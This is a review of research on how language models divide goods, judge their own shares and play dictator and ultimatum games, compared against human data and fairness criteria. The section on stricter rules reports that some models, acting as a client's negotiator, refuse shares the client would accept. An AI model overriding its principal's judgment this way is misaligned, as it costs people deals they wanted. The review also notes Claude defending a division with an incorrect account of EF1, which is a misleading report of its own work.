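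Describing the goods differently had little effect on how the models divided them. They divided "heirlooms" among siblings after a parent's death, or "machines" among the teams of a company, much as they divided "objects" among "people". Cookson and colleagues point out that each description was only a line long, and that more detail, such as a history of rivalry between the siblings, might have mattered more. The result still contrasts with Yaari and Bar-Hillel's experiment, in which people answered very differently depending on whether the same numbers described needs or tastes. An heirloom's sentimental value and a machine's usefulness don't differ in quite the way needs and tastes do, but one might have expected the models to treat them somewhat differently.

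Cookson and colleagues also listed the values by good instead of by person, so that each line showed how much everyone valued one good. They report the effect on fairness inconsistently. Their introduction says that Claude and Gemini became slightly fairer and GPT slightly less fair, but the section on the experiment says that Claude and Gemini became less fair and GPT hardly changed. The introduction matches the results in *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier version of the article that used a different random generator, so its description may have been carried over from there. In both accounts, Claude and Gemini achieved more total welfare, which makes sense because the new layout makes it easy to see who values each good most.

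The wording of the goal mattered more. One version of the prompt defined EF1 and asked for a division that was fair in that sense. All three models divided goods more fairly than when the prompt asked only for fairness, but their EF1 scores still fell as λ rose. Another version posed the same condition as a combinatorial problem, without mentioning fairness or dividing goods. With that version, the EF1 scores of GPT and Gemini stayed level as λ rose, but Claude's did not, and Claude still seemed to favour the total.

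GPT and Gemini found fairer divisions when the prompt left out the story about people and goods, even though the search was equally hard in both versions. This is good evidence that ability wasn't their only limit. Cookson and colleagues infer that the word "fairness" leads a model to mix the requested criterion with its own ideas, and they recommend giving a mathematical objective without that word. The results support this advice for only two of the three models and for a single criterion. The prompt also dropped the story and the word together, so the experiment can't show which change made the difference.

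### Two people and two goods

*Don't Try This at Home* includes a simpler test in which a fair division is obvious. Two people share two identical goods. The first values each good at 1, and the second values each at x. Giving each person one good satisfies EF1, while giving both to the second person maximizes total value when x is above 1. Cookson and colleagues ran each case 50 times, and the table shows how often the models split the goods evenly.

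| Model and request | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 5 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "fairest" | 100% | 90% | 68% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, EF1 | 100% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| Claude, "fairest" | 100% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude, EF1 | 100% | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemini, "fairest" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini, EF1 | 100% | 94% | 2% | 8% |

A failed search can't explain why Claude and Gemini gave both goods to one person. When the values were 1 and 10, Cookson and colleagues also asked Claude to explain its answer to the EF1 request. Claude had given both goods to the second person, and it argued that this satisfied EF1 because the first would "only envy the remaining object", but EF1 rules out that remaining envy.

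Claude applied the same definition correctly when doing so barely lowered the total. In an example with three people and 15 goods, the division with the largest total, 118, gives person 3 only one good, worth 9. Claude gave that person two more goods, which lowered the total by only 3 points and made the division envy-free. Cookson and colleagues conclude that Claude understands EF1 but rejects divisions with a low total. Both examples fit that conclusion, but two written explanations are weak evidence for it.

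In further runs of the two-person test, with other values for the first person, the models did not consistently maximize the total. When one person valued each good at 8 and the other at 10, Claude always split the two goods and Gemini did so in 94% of runs, although giving both to the second person would have raised the total from 18 to 20. Claude also split the goods in 60% of runs when the values were 5 and 10, but in only 22% when they were 1 and 2, even though the second person valued the goods twice as much in both cases.

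The order of the people also mattered, which it wouldn't if Gemini had a settled view about fairness. Gemini never split the goods when the values were 1 for the first person and 2 for the second, but always did when the values were swapped.

### Answers without written reasoning

In the main experiments, the models had to return a list assigning each object to a person, with no explanation. This is a severe restriction for a language model, which works through much of a problem by writing it out. Checking EF1 for five people means comparing 20 ordered pairs of bundles, which is far more work than finding the highest number in each column. Some of the apparent preference for welfare may therefore come from the format, as Hosseini and Khanna's results with fixed formats also suggest. Cookson and colleagues left out o1 and o1-mini, OpenAI's early reasoning models, because of their cost.

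*Don't Try This at Home* puts more weight on what the models couldn't do. Its random instances gave each person an independent value from 0 to 10 for every good, so people's tastes differed and the totals of their values were usually similar. On these instances, GPT and Gemini did worse than letting people take turns choosing, as measured by EF1, the product of utilities and total utility. A preference for welfare can't explain these results, since welfare was lower too. Claude did better, reaching about 99% of the largest possible total utility. The paper's main conclusion was that the models weren't ready to divide goods in the real world.

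The later article tested the same three models on instances generated to have a sharper conflict, and concluded that the models favoured welfare. The two conclusions are compatible, because a model can favour a large total and still be bad at reaching it. But the change in conclusion shows how much the result depends on the instances.

### Comparing one person's points with another's

When one person's points total 1,050 and another's total 450, the first person may stand to gain more from the goods or may just use higher numbers. The welfare score counts the higher total as a larger gain, while EF1 and the Nash rule are unaffected by the difference in totals. A model that gives most of the goods to the person with the higher total may therefore be taking the numbers at face value. The prompts in the earlier version encouraged this by describing a higher score as "a greater desire to receive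 that object".

Spliddit avoids the problem by giving everyone 1,000 points, and the models came much closer to EF1 there. They also did better on Spliddit than on random instances with equal totals, so the scale of the numbers can't be the whole explanation. Most Spliddit instances are smaller than the default random ones, and Spliddit users may disagree more about which goods they want, which would make envy easier to avoid.

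The earlier version reports that Claude reached about 95% of the largest possible total on these instances and came closer to EF1 than a program that maximized the total. Claude may have given up some of the total for fairness, or it may have missed the maximum and reached a fairer division by accident.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* offers some support for the welfare conclusion from a task that doesn't depend on how much people say they want things. A model repeatedly assigns jobs to recipients, some of whom produce a higher return than others. The benchmark measures efficiency by return on investment and inequality by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of how unevenly something is spread. Many models strongly favoured efficiency. However, productivity might seem a better reason than a high score on a wish list for giving someone more, so a model could favour efficiency when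 assigning jobs but not when dividing an inheritance.

Cookson and colleagues did not ask people to divide the same instances, and they acknowledge that human judges should evaluate the models' divisions. Without such judgements, a low EF1 score shows only that a model departed from one criterion, and people may depart from it too. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents, for example, often chose the division with the largest total when the numbers described tastes. The Bonn students saw values that added up to 100 for each person, so their answers don't show how they would have treated someone whose values were all twice as high.

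## Judging one's own share: people and models on the same questions

Cookson and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' divisions, but such answers exist for the simpler task of judging a share. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), Hosseini and colleagues asked 150 people whether they would accept a share that somebody else had given them. Han and colleagues later asked language models the same questions in the same order, with the same goods and values.

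### Four pirates and ten items

Each respondent imagined being one of four pirates who had found ten items. In one sample question, the respondent values the whole treasure at $241, with items ranging from $2 for a stone bust to $48 for a silver brick. The respondent gets a jacket and a rum barrel, worth $58 together. The other three pirates get bundles that the respondent values at $17, $73 and $93. The question is "Do you find your share acceptable?"

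A quarter of $241 is $60.25, so the share falls $2.25 short of proportionality. It also isn't envy-free, because the respondent would prefer two of the other bundles. But from the respondent's side, it meets all three weaker criteria. Almost any extra item would bring it up to a quarter, which satisfies PROP1. Without its best item, the $93 bundle would be worth only $53, which satisfies EF1. The items can't be sorted into four piles each worth $59 or more, so the respondent's bundle also reaches the maximin share.

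Hosseini and colleagues used five versions of the question, with 30 people answering ten questions in each. The simplest version hides how the other pirates split the remaining items. The second shows every bundle, as in the example. The third also shows every bundle but asks whether the respondent would like to keep their share or swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping it as judging it fair. The last two versions repeat the second and third but add how much each of the other pirates values their own bundle and the respondent's.

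The values were random whole numbers from 1 to 50. Hosseini and colleagues chose the divisions so that a share meeting a weak criterion would not also meet a strong one. Every MMS or PROP1 share was worth less than a quarter of the treasure to the respondent, and every EF1 division contained a bundle that the respondent preferred to their own. The version with hidden bundles also included shares just below the maximin share and shares worth at least half the treasure.

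The participants were experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and all lived in the United States or Canada. They first practised working out what a bundle was worth.

### What people accepted

The table gives the estimated percentage of shares that a typical participant would accept, or decline to swap. The estimates come from Han and colleagues' statistical analysis of the human answers. They are somewhat more extreme than the raw percentages because the analysis accounts for some people accepting more readily than others.

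| Question | Information shown | EF | PROP | PROP1 | MMS | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable? | Own bundle only | | 94 | 88 | 87 | |
| Acceptable? | All bundles | 94 | 98 | 91 | 82 | 64 |
| Acceptable? | All bundles, others' values | 82 | 80 | 52 | 61 | 69 |
| Swap? | All bundles | 95 | 44 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Swap? | All bundles, others' values | 70 | 24 | 9 | 8 | 11 |

When people saw only their own bundle, they accepted nearly every bundle worth at least their maximin share, but only about 5% of those worth just less. Hosseini and colleagues found no significant difference in acceptance among bundles that met the maximin share, those that met proportionality up to one good, those that met proportionality, and those worth half the treasure. They suggest that the maximin share explains much of what people find acceptable.

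People are unlikely to have calculated their maximin share (MMS), which would require searching through thousands of ways to sort ten items into piles. A rough sense of a decent share would produce much the same answers. Shares below the MMS threshold were on average smaller than shares that met it by about a tenth of the treasure's value, so somebody who accepted only shares worth at least a fifth of the treasure would seem to be following MMS. In one of the researchers' analyses, the best predictor of acceptance was whether the share met the MMS threshold, but in another it was the fraction of the treasure received.

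The choice of question had a much larger effect than the choice between these criteria. With every bundle visible, people found 73% of shares acceptable but kept only 31% when they could swap. These answers are compatible, because the pirate with $58 may be content with the share and still take $93 if offered it. A refusal to swap is therefore a poor measure of fairness, and an average over both questions mixes two different judgements.

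People also considered different things depending on the question. The best predictors of their answers about acceptability were mostly features of their own bundle, while the best predictor of their answers about swapping was how much they could gain by taking someone else's.

### How often models matched people

Han and colleagues paired a run of each model with each of the 150 people and kept the model's earlier answers in the conversation. The table shows how often each model's answers matched those of the paired individuals (pointwise accuracy) and the most common human answers (modal accuracy).

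| Model | Pointwise accuracy | Modal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 67% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 69% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 60% |

Neither larger size nor better reasoning made models agree more with people. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), matched people's answers most often. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning at length, matched them least often. People accepted about 55% of all the shares, so a program that accepted every share would have matched them about as often as DeepSeek-R1 did.

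GPT-5.6-Terra was the newest model in the study, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes it as the lower-cost tier of a family whose flagship is Sol. Han and colleagues ran Terra at a medium level of reasoning, and Sol might have answered differently. But Terra solved 85% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, so it could do arithmetic such as dividing $241 by four. Its disagreement with people must therefore come mainly from the standard it applied.

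The smallest models that Han and colleagues tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accepted shares meeting strong and weak criteria at similar rates. Larger models distinguished between the criteria increasingly sharply, and the largest did so more sharply than people do. This pattern comes from only a handful of models, but if it is general, a model that becomes more consistent will at first resemble people more and then less.

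### How high a model could score

The 1,500 human answers cover 372 distinct questions, or about four answers per question, which is very few for identifying the majority view. If 60% of all people would accept a certain share, most of a randomly chosen group of four would accept it only 48% of the time. The group would be evenly split 35% of the time, and most would refuse 18% of the time. In a group of 20, most would accept 76% of the time. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined how many people need to label the same item before researchers can tell how divided the labelers are, and found that the estimates kept improving noticeably up to about 20 people.

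Four answers are usually enough to identify the majority view when people largely agree. If 80% of people would accept, four answers will show that majority 82% of the time. Modal accuracy is therefore least reliable on the questions that divide people most, where even a model that always gave the true majority answer would lose points.

The uncertainty in the modal scores is also understated, because Han and colleagues calculated it as if there were 1,500 independent comparisons. There were only 372 distinct questions, so the margins should be about twice as wide, at roughly four or five points either way. Even with these wider margins, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 are clearly different, but GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma are not clearly different from one another.

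Modal accuracy was higher than pointwise accuracy for every model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same pattern in text labelling, where models generally agreed more with the majority vote of three people than with the individuals. A majority vote removes much of the variation between individuals, which no model could predict from the question alone.

That variation also limits pointwise accuracy. Han and colleagues estimate the limit by always giving the most common human answer to each question. This matches 81% of the 310 answers they had set aside to test fine-tuned models. The figure ranges from 66% for the swap question with everyone's values to 88% for two of the other versions.

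These limits are too high because the researchers calculated the most common answer from the same people they compared it with. If four people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, all four would agree one time in eight, half the time they would split three to one, and three times in eight they would tie. The most common answer would therefore match 69% of them on average, although any prediction of a new toss would be right only half the time. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) warns of a similar upward bias in its own estimate of the highest achievable agreement.

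The size of the bias depends on how disagreement is spread across the questions. If people split 80 to 20 on every question, the method would give 81%, and the true limit would be 80%. If they were unanimous on 40% of the questions and evenly split on the rest, the method would also give 81%, but the true limit would be 70%. If we treat every question as yes-or-no with four answers, the true limit should lie between 70% and 80%. Phi-4's 67% may therefore be close to the best possible score, while DeepSeek-R1's 55% is well below it.

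Models matched people best on questions where people agreed with each other, especially those with very small or very large shares. They matched people least well on the weaker criteria.

### The same ranking with a higher threshold

The table gives the percentage of shares that people and models accepted or declined to swap, across all versions in which each criterion appeared.

| | EF | PROP | PROP1 | MMS | EF1 |
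|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81 | 66 | 48 | 46 | 39 |
| Phi-4-14B | 97 | 64 | 21 | 19 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74 | 41 | 15 | 12 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 55 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82 | 58 | 42 | 42 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 53 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 48 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100 | 47 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4 |

People and models both accept envy-free divisions most often and proportional ones next. For most of them, the three weaker criteria come last, with no significant differences between the three. EF1 looks slightly less popular among people partly because it didn't appear in the version with hidden bundles, where people accepted the most shares. In the other four versions, people accepted roughly 40% of shares under each of the weaker criteria.

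When shares met only a weaker criterion, people's acceptance rate fell to nearly 50%, while the rates for GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell almost to zero.

These two models and DeepSeek-R1 seem to have required at least a quarter of the treasure when they saw only their own bundle. They accepted 33% or 34% of the MMS, PROP1 and PROP shares in that version, and exactly a third of those shares were proportional, meaning worth at least a quarter. People accepted 80% of the same shares. A person offered $58 out of $241 would probably have accepted, while any of the three models would probably have refused because the offer was $2.25 less than a quarter.

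People and models answered much more alike when the question was about swapping. When shown only their own values, a typical participant kept 6% of PROP1 shares, 4% of MMS shares and 10% of EF1 shares, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept none. People kept 44% of proportional shares. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each kept exactly 27%, probably the shares for which no other bundle was worth more. Some people apparently kept a proportional share even though another pirate had something they valued more.

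The models' stricter standard comes mostly from how they interpret "acceptable". People distinguished an acceptable share from the best available one, but GPT-5.6-Terra almost equated the two. When every bundle was visible, it found 30% of shares acceptable and kept 26% in the swap versions.

DeepSeek-70B is the exception, because its rates are close to people's in every column. It is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, yet its answers resemble those of neither. Its similarity to people is partly superficial, because it refused 30% of the shares worth at least half the treasure, which people almost always accepted. In two of the versions, more than half of the variation in its answers was between conversations, compared with less than a third for people in any version. DeepSeek-70B apparently tended to keep accepting or keep refusing within a conversation. Combining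 conversations in which it mostly accepted with others in which it mostly refused can produce the same average as people who judge each share separately.

### Changing the information and the wording

Each pair of numbers below shows the percentage of shares accepted before and after one change to the question. The comparison for the first change covers only PROP, PROP1 and MMS, the criteria common to both versions. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

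| | Seeing all bundles | Asking about a swap | Adding others' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 → 86 | 73 → 31* | 58 → 47* |
| Phi-4-14B | 36 → 69* | 63 → 26* | 50 → 39* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4 → 43* | 42 → 28* | 38 → 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 → 45* | 43 → 27* | 40 → 29* |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77 → 73 | 58 → 36* | 55 → 40* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 → 14* | 25 → 46* | 27 → 44* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 → 19* | 28 → 26 | 30 → 25 |
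| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33 → 19* | 30 → 26 | 30 → 26 |

Seeing the other bundles made little difference to people's answers, but it changed those of every model except DeepSeek-70B. The three advanced reasoning models accepted a proportional share when the other bundles were hidden, but often refused one when they could see a bundle they valued more. Phi-4, Gemma and Gemini 2.5 Flash became more likely to accept their share. A model could therefore assess the same offer differently depending on how much of the deal the user includes in the prompt.

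Models accepted fewer shares when Han and colleagues replaced "acceptable" with "fair", or asked about the whole "allocation" instead of the respondent's "share". The advanced reasoning models were less sensitive to the change from "acceptable" to "fair", so the word "acceptable" can't fully explain their strictness.

Han and colleagues also replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees, and the treasure with a prize or disaster relief. They report that the overall pattern held, with effects limited to particular criteria, but some of those effects were large. With hidden bundles, Phi-4 accepted every proportional share in the pirate version but only 27% in the refugee version. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted more MMS shares in the refugee version (43%) than in the pirate version (7%).

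No people answered these variants, so it isn't clear whether their answers would be stable too. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents divided the same fruit very differently when the numbers represented needs instead of tastes. People might well judge a share of blankets and water containers by a different standard than a share of pirate treasure.

A one-sentence persona strongly affected some models. When Han and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was generous and cared about others, it accepted 35% of MMS shares in the version with hidden bundles, up from none. It accepted 37% of the shares worth at least half the goods, down from all of them. When told that it was selfish, Phi-4 accepted 3% of proportional shares, down from all of them.

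Han and colleagues note that personas didn't raise or lower acceptance uniformly. But a generous person has good reason to accept a smaller share and refuse an excessive one, so Gemini's answers in this version fit its persona well. These answers are also easier to interpret than the persona results from the construction tasks, because judging a share doesn't require finding a division. Gemini 2.5 Pro's strict cut-off is apparently a default that one sentence can change.

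### Swaps that help one side or both

In the last version, respondents chose whether to swap and could see everyone's values. Han and colleagues call a swap selfish if only the respondent gains, selfless if the other pirate gains at the respondent's expense, and Pareto if neither side loses. The table gives the percentage of opportunities to swap that respondents took.

| | Selfish | Pareto | Selfless |
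|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 48 | 17 |
| Phi-4-14B | 99 | 85 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 80 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 83 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 79 | 85 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35 | 85 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 99 | 85 | 0 |

Every model took at least 80% of the mutually beneficial swaps, while people took fewer than half. Five models took exactly 85%. They may all have passed up the same few swaps because a third pirate had a bundle worth even more to them.

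Han and colleagues conclude that models are more self-interested than people. This is true of Phi-4, GPT-5.6-Terra and the two Gemini models, which took nearly every chance to gain at somebody else's expense, but not of DeepSeek-R1, which took such chances about half as often as people did. When DeepSeek-R1 couldn't see the others' values, it kept only the shares that the Gemini models kept. It held back only when it could see that the other pirate would lose. It may have been considerate, or it may have assumed that the other pirate would have to agree to the swap, which the question left unclear.

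This behaviour also explains DeepSeek-R1's unusual results in the previous table. All of its acceptances of MMS and PROP1 shares came from this one version. These acceptances count as judgements that the share is fair, but DeepSeek-R1 may have accepted only because it found nobody to trade with.

The evidence that people make selfless swaps is limited. They made seven in 41 opportunities, and Hosseini and colleagues decline to draw a strong conclusion from so few cases. However, people made losing swaps much less often, 8 times in 289, when they couldn't see the others' values.

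Some of the seven were probably mistakes. Swapping cannot help either side in an envy-free division, yet a typical participant swapped away an estimated 30% of envy-free shares in this version, compared with 5% when they saw only their own values. Participants also took longer when they saw other people's values. They could easily have confused the value they placed on Pirate 1's bundle with the value Pirate 1 placed on theirs.

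The same confusion could explain why people missed so many mutually beneficial swaps. The models may therefore have done better on these swaps because they compared the bundles more accurately, and the gap in selfless swaps is only weak evidence that people are more generous.

### The reasons models wrote down

DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4 produced written reasoning before they answered. Han and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, read all 4,500 pieces of reasoning and label each with its main criterion. The possible labels were each of the formal criteria, an equal split, the answering model's own payoff alone, and no criterion.

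When all three models could see only their own bundle, they mostly checked whether they had received a quarter of the total, which accounted for 75 to 100% of their reasoning. When they were asked about swapping, 65 to 97% of their reasoning concerned only their own payoff, except in envy-free divisions. When they were asked about acceptability and could see all the bundles, they most often used proportionality if they saw only their own values and envy-freeness if they also saw everyone else's. If the division was envy-free, envy-freeness was the main criterion in every version.

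Han and colleagues conclude that the criterion a model uses depends much more on the question than on the division. People appear to behave similarly, since their answers also depended on the size of their share for one question and on the gain from a swap for the other. However, the evidence about people comes from predicting their answers, while the evidence about models comes from the models' explanations, which may not show how they reached their decisions.

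The labels somewhat exaggerate the shift. A pirate who swaps whenever another bundle is worth more and one who keeps only envy-free shares make the same comparison and reach the same decision, although one mentions profit and the other envy. Han and colleagues didn't analyse the reasoning of GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but each gave nearly the same proportion of favourable answers to both questions.

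The models may also have switched from proportionality to envy-freeness because they used whichever criterion was easier to check with the numbers given. The sample questions that show only the respondent's values include the total value of the treasure, so a model can divide it by four. The sample questions with everyone's values leave out that total and the value of each item, and list what the respondent thinks each bundle is worth. Comparing bundles is then easier than working out a quarter of the total. If so, the switch would have little to do with learning how much the others valued their shares.

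To check the labels, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. The two judges assigned the same criterion to 77.5% of the responses. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.70. The most common criterion was the same for both judges in 68 of 75 combinations of model, version and type of division.

However, both judges knew which criterion each division satisfied. Han and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave that criterion as its label when the reasoning had used another. The same error could inflate the apparent role of envy-freeness in envy-free divisions. That result could also arise because a model that checks the other bundles and finds none better will naturally mention this.

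### When a stricter rule does harm

Han and colleagues argue that a stricter fairness rule is not safer. With indivisible goods, a fully envy-free or proportional division often doesn't exist, so people have to settle for something close. A model that negotiates for someone and accepts only divisions that fully meet such a standard may refuse a share that its client would have taken. It could then block an agreement that would have left everyone, including the client, better off.

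The pirates' answers support part of this. When people saw only their own bundle, they usually accepted a share just under a quarter, while GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always rejected such a share. These models would therefore represent a client badly if the client's own judgement is the standard.

Whether a refusal does harm depends on the alternative. If there would be no deal, turning down $58 because it is $2.25 short would be foolish. If the pirates can still rearrange the goods, holding out might bring a better offer, and a negotiator who accepts everything the client would tolerate may give away too much. The experiment doesn't distinguish these situations, because nothing in the question suggests that refusing has a downside. A model might call a share unacceptable and still take it when told that the alternative is nothing.

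The strictest models took 85% of the swaps that would have hurt neither side, while people missed more than half of them. These results also suggest that strict models don't block mutual gains. A model that compares bundles accurately could be a valuable negotiator once the other side offers a deal that benefits both.

Han and colleagues extend the argument to medical triage, where a strict model might withhold treatment because no allocation is perfectly fair. This goes further beyond their evidence, because triage means dividing treatment among other people, and their models judged only their own shares. A model that rejects less than a full quarter for itself won't necessarily reject it for everyone else. When Hosseini and Khanna had models divide goods among other people, the models often gave one person far less than another.

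Their concern about many systems using the same rule has better support. GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from different companies, but their acceptance rates differ by less than four points for every criterion. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* likewise reports far more agreement among models than between models and human readers. If several heirs each used such a model, all the models might reject a division that most of the heirs would have accepted. To find out whether the models would keep refusing when they stood to lose by it, an experimenter would have to attach a loss to refusal, as the ultimatum game does by leaving both sides with nothing.

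## Splitting money with another party: dictator and ultimatum games

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. In the dictator game, the dictator chooses the split and the recipient can't reject it. Both games avoid the main difficulty of dividing goods, because a dollar is worth the same to both players and half of $100 is easy to work out. A failure to find the equal split therefore can't explain an unequal answer.

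A player who cared only about money would keep everything as a dictator and accept any positive offer as a responder. A proposer who expected responders to behave this way would offer almost nothing. People usually share more. In the human ultimatum game experiments summarized in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average, and half is the most common offer. Dictators give less, about 28% on average, according to an earlier meta-analysis cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025).

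### Being ahead and being behind

Economists often describe such behaviour with a formula that Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed in 1999. If player i receives xᵢ and the other player receives xⱼ, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The weight α measures how much player i dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Only one weight applies in a given unequal split. Someone with β = 0.3 who keeps $70 and gives $30 is ahead by $40, so their utility is 70 − 0.3 × 40 = 58.

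For a dictator, let the pot be 1 and let p be the share given away. Up to p = ½, the dictator is ahead by 1 − 2p, and

U = (1 − p) − β(1 − 2p) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)p

This rises with p exactly when β is greater than ½. Giving away a dollar costs a dollar but narrows the gap by two, so it is worth doing if each dollar of the gap matters more than 50 cents. Beyond p = ½, the dictator is behind, and

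U = (1 − p) − α(2p − 1) = (1 + α) − (1 + 2α)p

This falls as p rises, provided α isn't negative. An equal split is therefore the single best choice when β exceeds ½, and keeping everything is best when β is below ½. At exactly ½, the dictator is indifferent between giving nothing, half, or any amount in between.

The other weight, α, matters to the responder in the ultimatum game. Accepting a share s below half gives a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), and rejecting it gives 0, so the responder rejects any share smaller than α/(1 + 2α). Fehr and Schmidt chose weights to match earlier ultimatum experiments. In their calibration, 30% of people have α = 0 and accept any offer, 30% have α = 0.5 and accept at least 25%, 30% have α = 1 and accept at least 33%, and 10% have α = 4 and accept at least 44%. A proposer who cares only about money and faces a random responder from this group should offer a third,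 which 90% would accept. A generous offer in the ultimatum game may therefore come from a selfish player. In the dictator game, the recipient can't reject the offer, so it better tests whether someone wants to share.

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, combined 85 sets of estimates for people and found an average weight of 0.43 on being behind and 0.29 on being ahead. A revision that covers more studies, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), raised these to 0.47 and 0.33. The formula predicts that a dictator with either average weight on being ahead would keep the whole pot, but most dictators give something. Some people have weights above ½, which the averages don't show, and because the formula is linear, it can't account for anyone who prefers to give 30%. People's weights also depend on the task. Nunnari and Pozzi found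 that people disliked being ahead more, and being behind less, in individual choices than in games where the other player's actions count.

### Ten models as dictators

In the US Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In their version of the dictator game, the recipient could reject the offer, but the dictator then kept the whole pot, so offering nothing guaranteed the dictator the most money.

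The prompts described the game in three ways. In one, the model advised a "Player A" on what to offer. In another, it took the role of Player A. In the third, the model itself was a player and divided a pot "between us", with the user as the recipient. Each model gave about 120 answers. The table shows the estimated percentage of the pot that each model offered.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Splitting with the user |
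|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 44 | 16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 51 | 29 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 44 | 36 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 47 | 34 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 45 | 54 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 54 | 51 |

As players, most of the models offered close to half, well above the human average of 28%. Google's Gemma 3 gave nothing in any version, and its responses described this as the rational, self-interested choice. Maverick gave almost nothing except when the user was the recipient.

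Scout and the two Mistral Small models changed most between roles. As advisers, they told Player A to keep almost everything, but in Player A's place they offered about half. These answers may be consistent, because an adviser who recommends sharing gives away a client's money, whereas a model playing for itself loses nothing by sharing money it has no use for. A tendency to please the user doesn't explain the whole difference, since both Mistral Small models gave less to the user than to an absent Player B.

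Cook and colleagues also ran a control game in which the other player chose which of the two shares to take. A selfish player should then split the pot equally, and all eight models in the published results offered roughly half. Gemma 3 clearly responded to the change in rules. The control is weaker evidence that OLMo 2 or Phi 4 did, because a model that always answers "half" would also pass.

### The fitted weights

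Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the offers to compare the models with people. They published the weights as natural logarithms, which the table converts into ordinary numbers. The table gives none for Gemma 3 because its answers never varied.

| Model | Weight on being ahead | Weight on being behind |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
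| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Phi 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| People (Nunnari and Pozzi) | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The human figures in the last row differ from those in the working paper. Cook and colleagues use α for the weight on being ahead and β for the weight on being behind, the reverse of Fehr and Schmidt. They cite Nunnari and Pozzi for human values of −0.86 for α and −0.71 for β, which convert to 0.42 and 0.49. They compare 0.42 with the models' weight on being ahead, but it is close to the human weight on being behind. The other figure, 0.49, does not match either of the published averages for being ahead, 0.29 and 0.33.

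OLMo 2's weight on being ahead is almost 13 times the correct human average of 0.29, not about 9 times, as it would be with an average of 0.42. Maverick's weight is still below the human average.

The size of the models' weights means little, however. Cook and colleagues assume that a model chooses an offer p with a probability proportional to exp(v(p)/λ), where v(p) is the utility of the offer and λ measures random variation. In Fehr and Schmidt's notation, v rises at a rate of 2β − 1 up to half the pot and falls at a rate of 1 + 2α beyond it. The probabilities therefore depend only on two ratios:

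(2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ

Two ratios can't determine three unknown numbers. The published fit for OLMo 2 has weights of 3.7 on being ahead and 1.1 on being behind, with λ = 0.37. Weights of 2.1 and 0.3 with half as much random variation predict the same offers, as do weights of 6.9 and 2.7 with twice as much.

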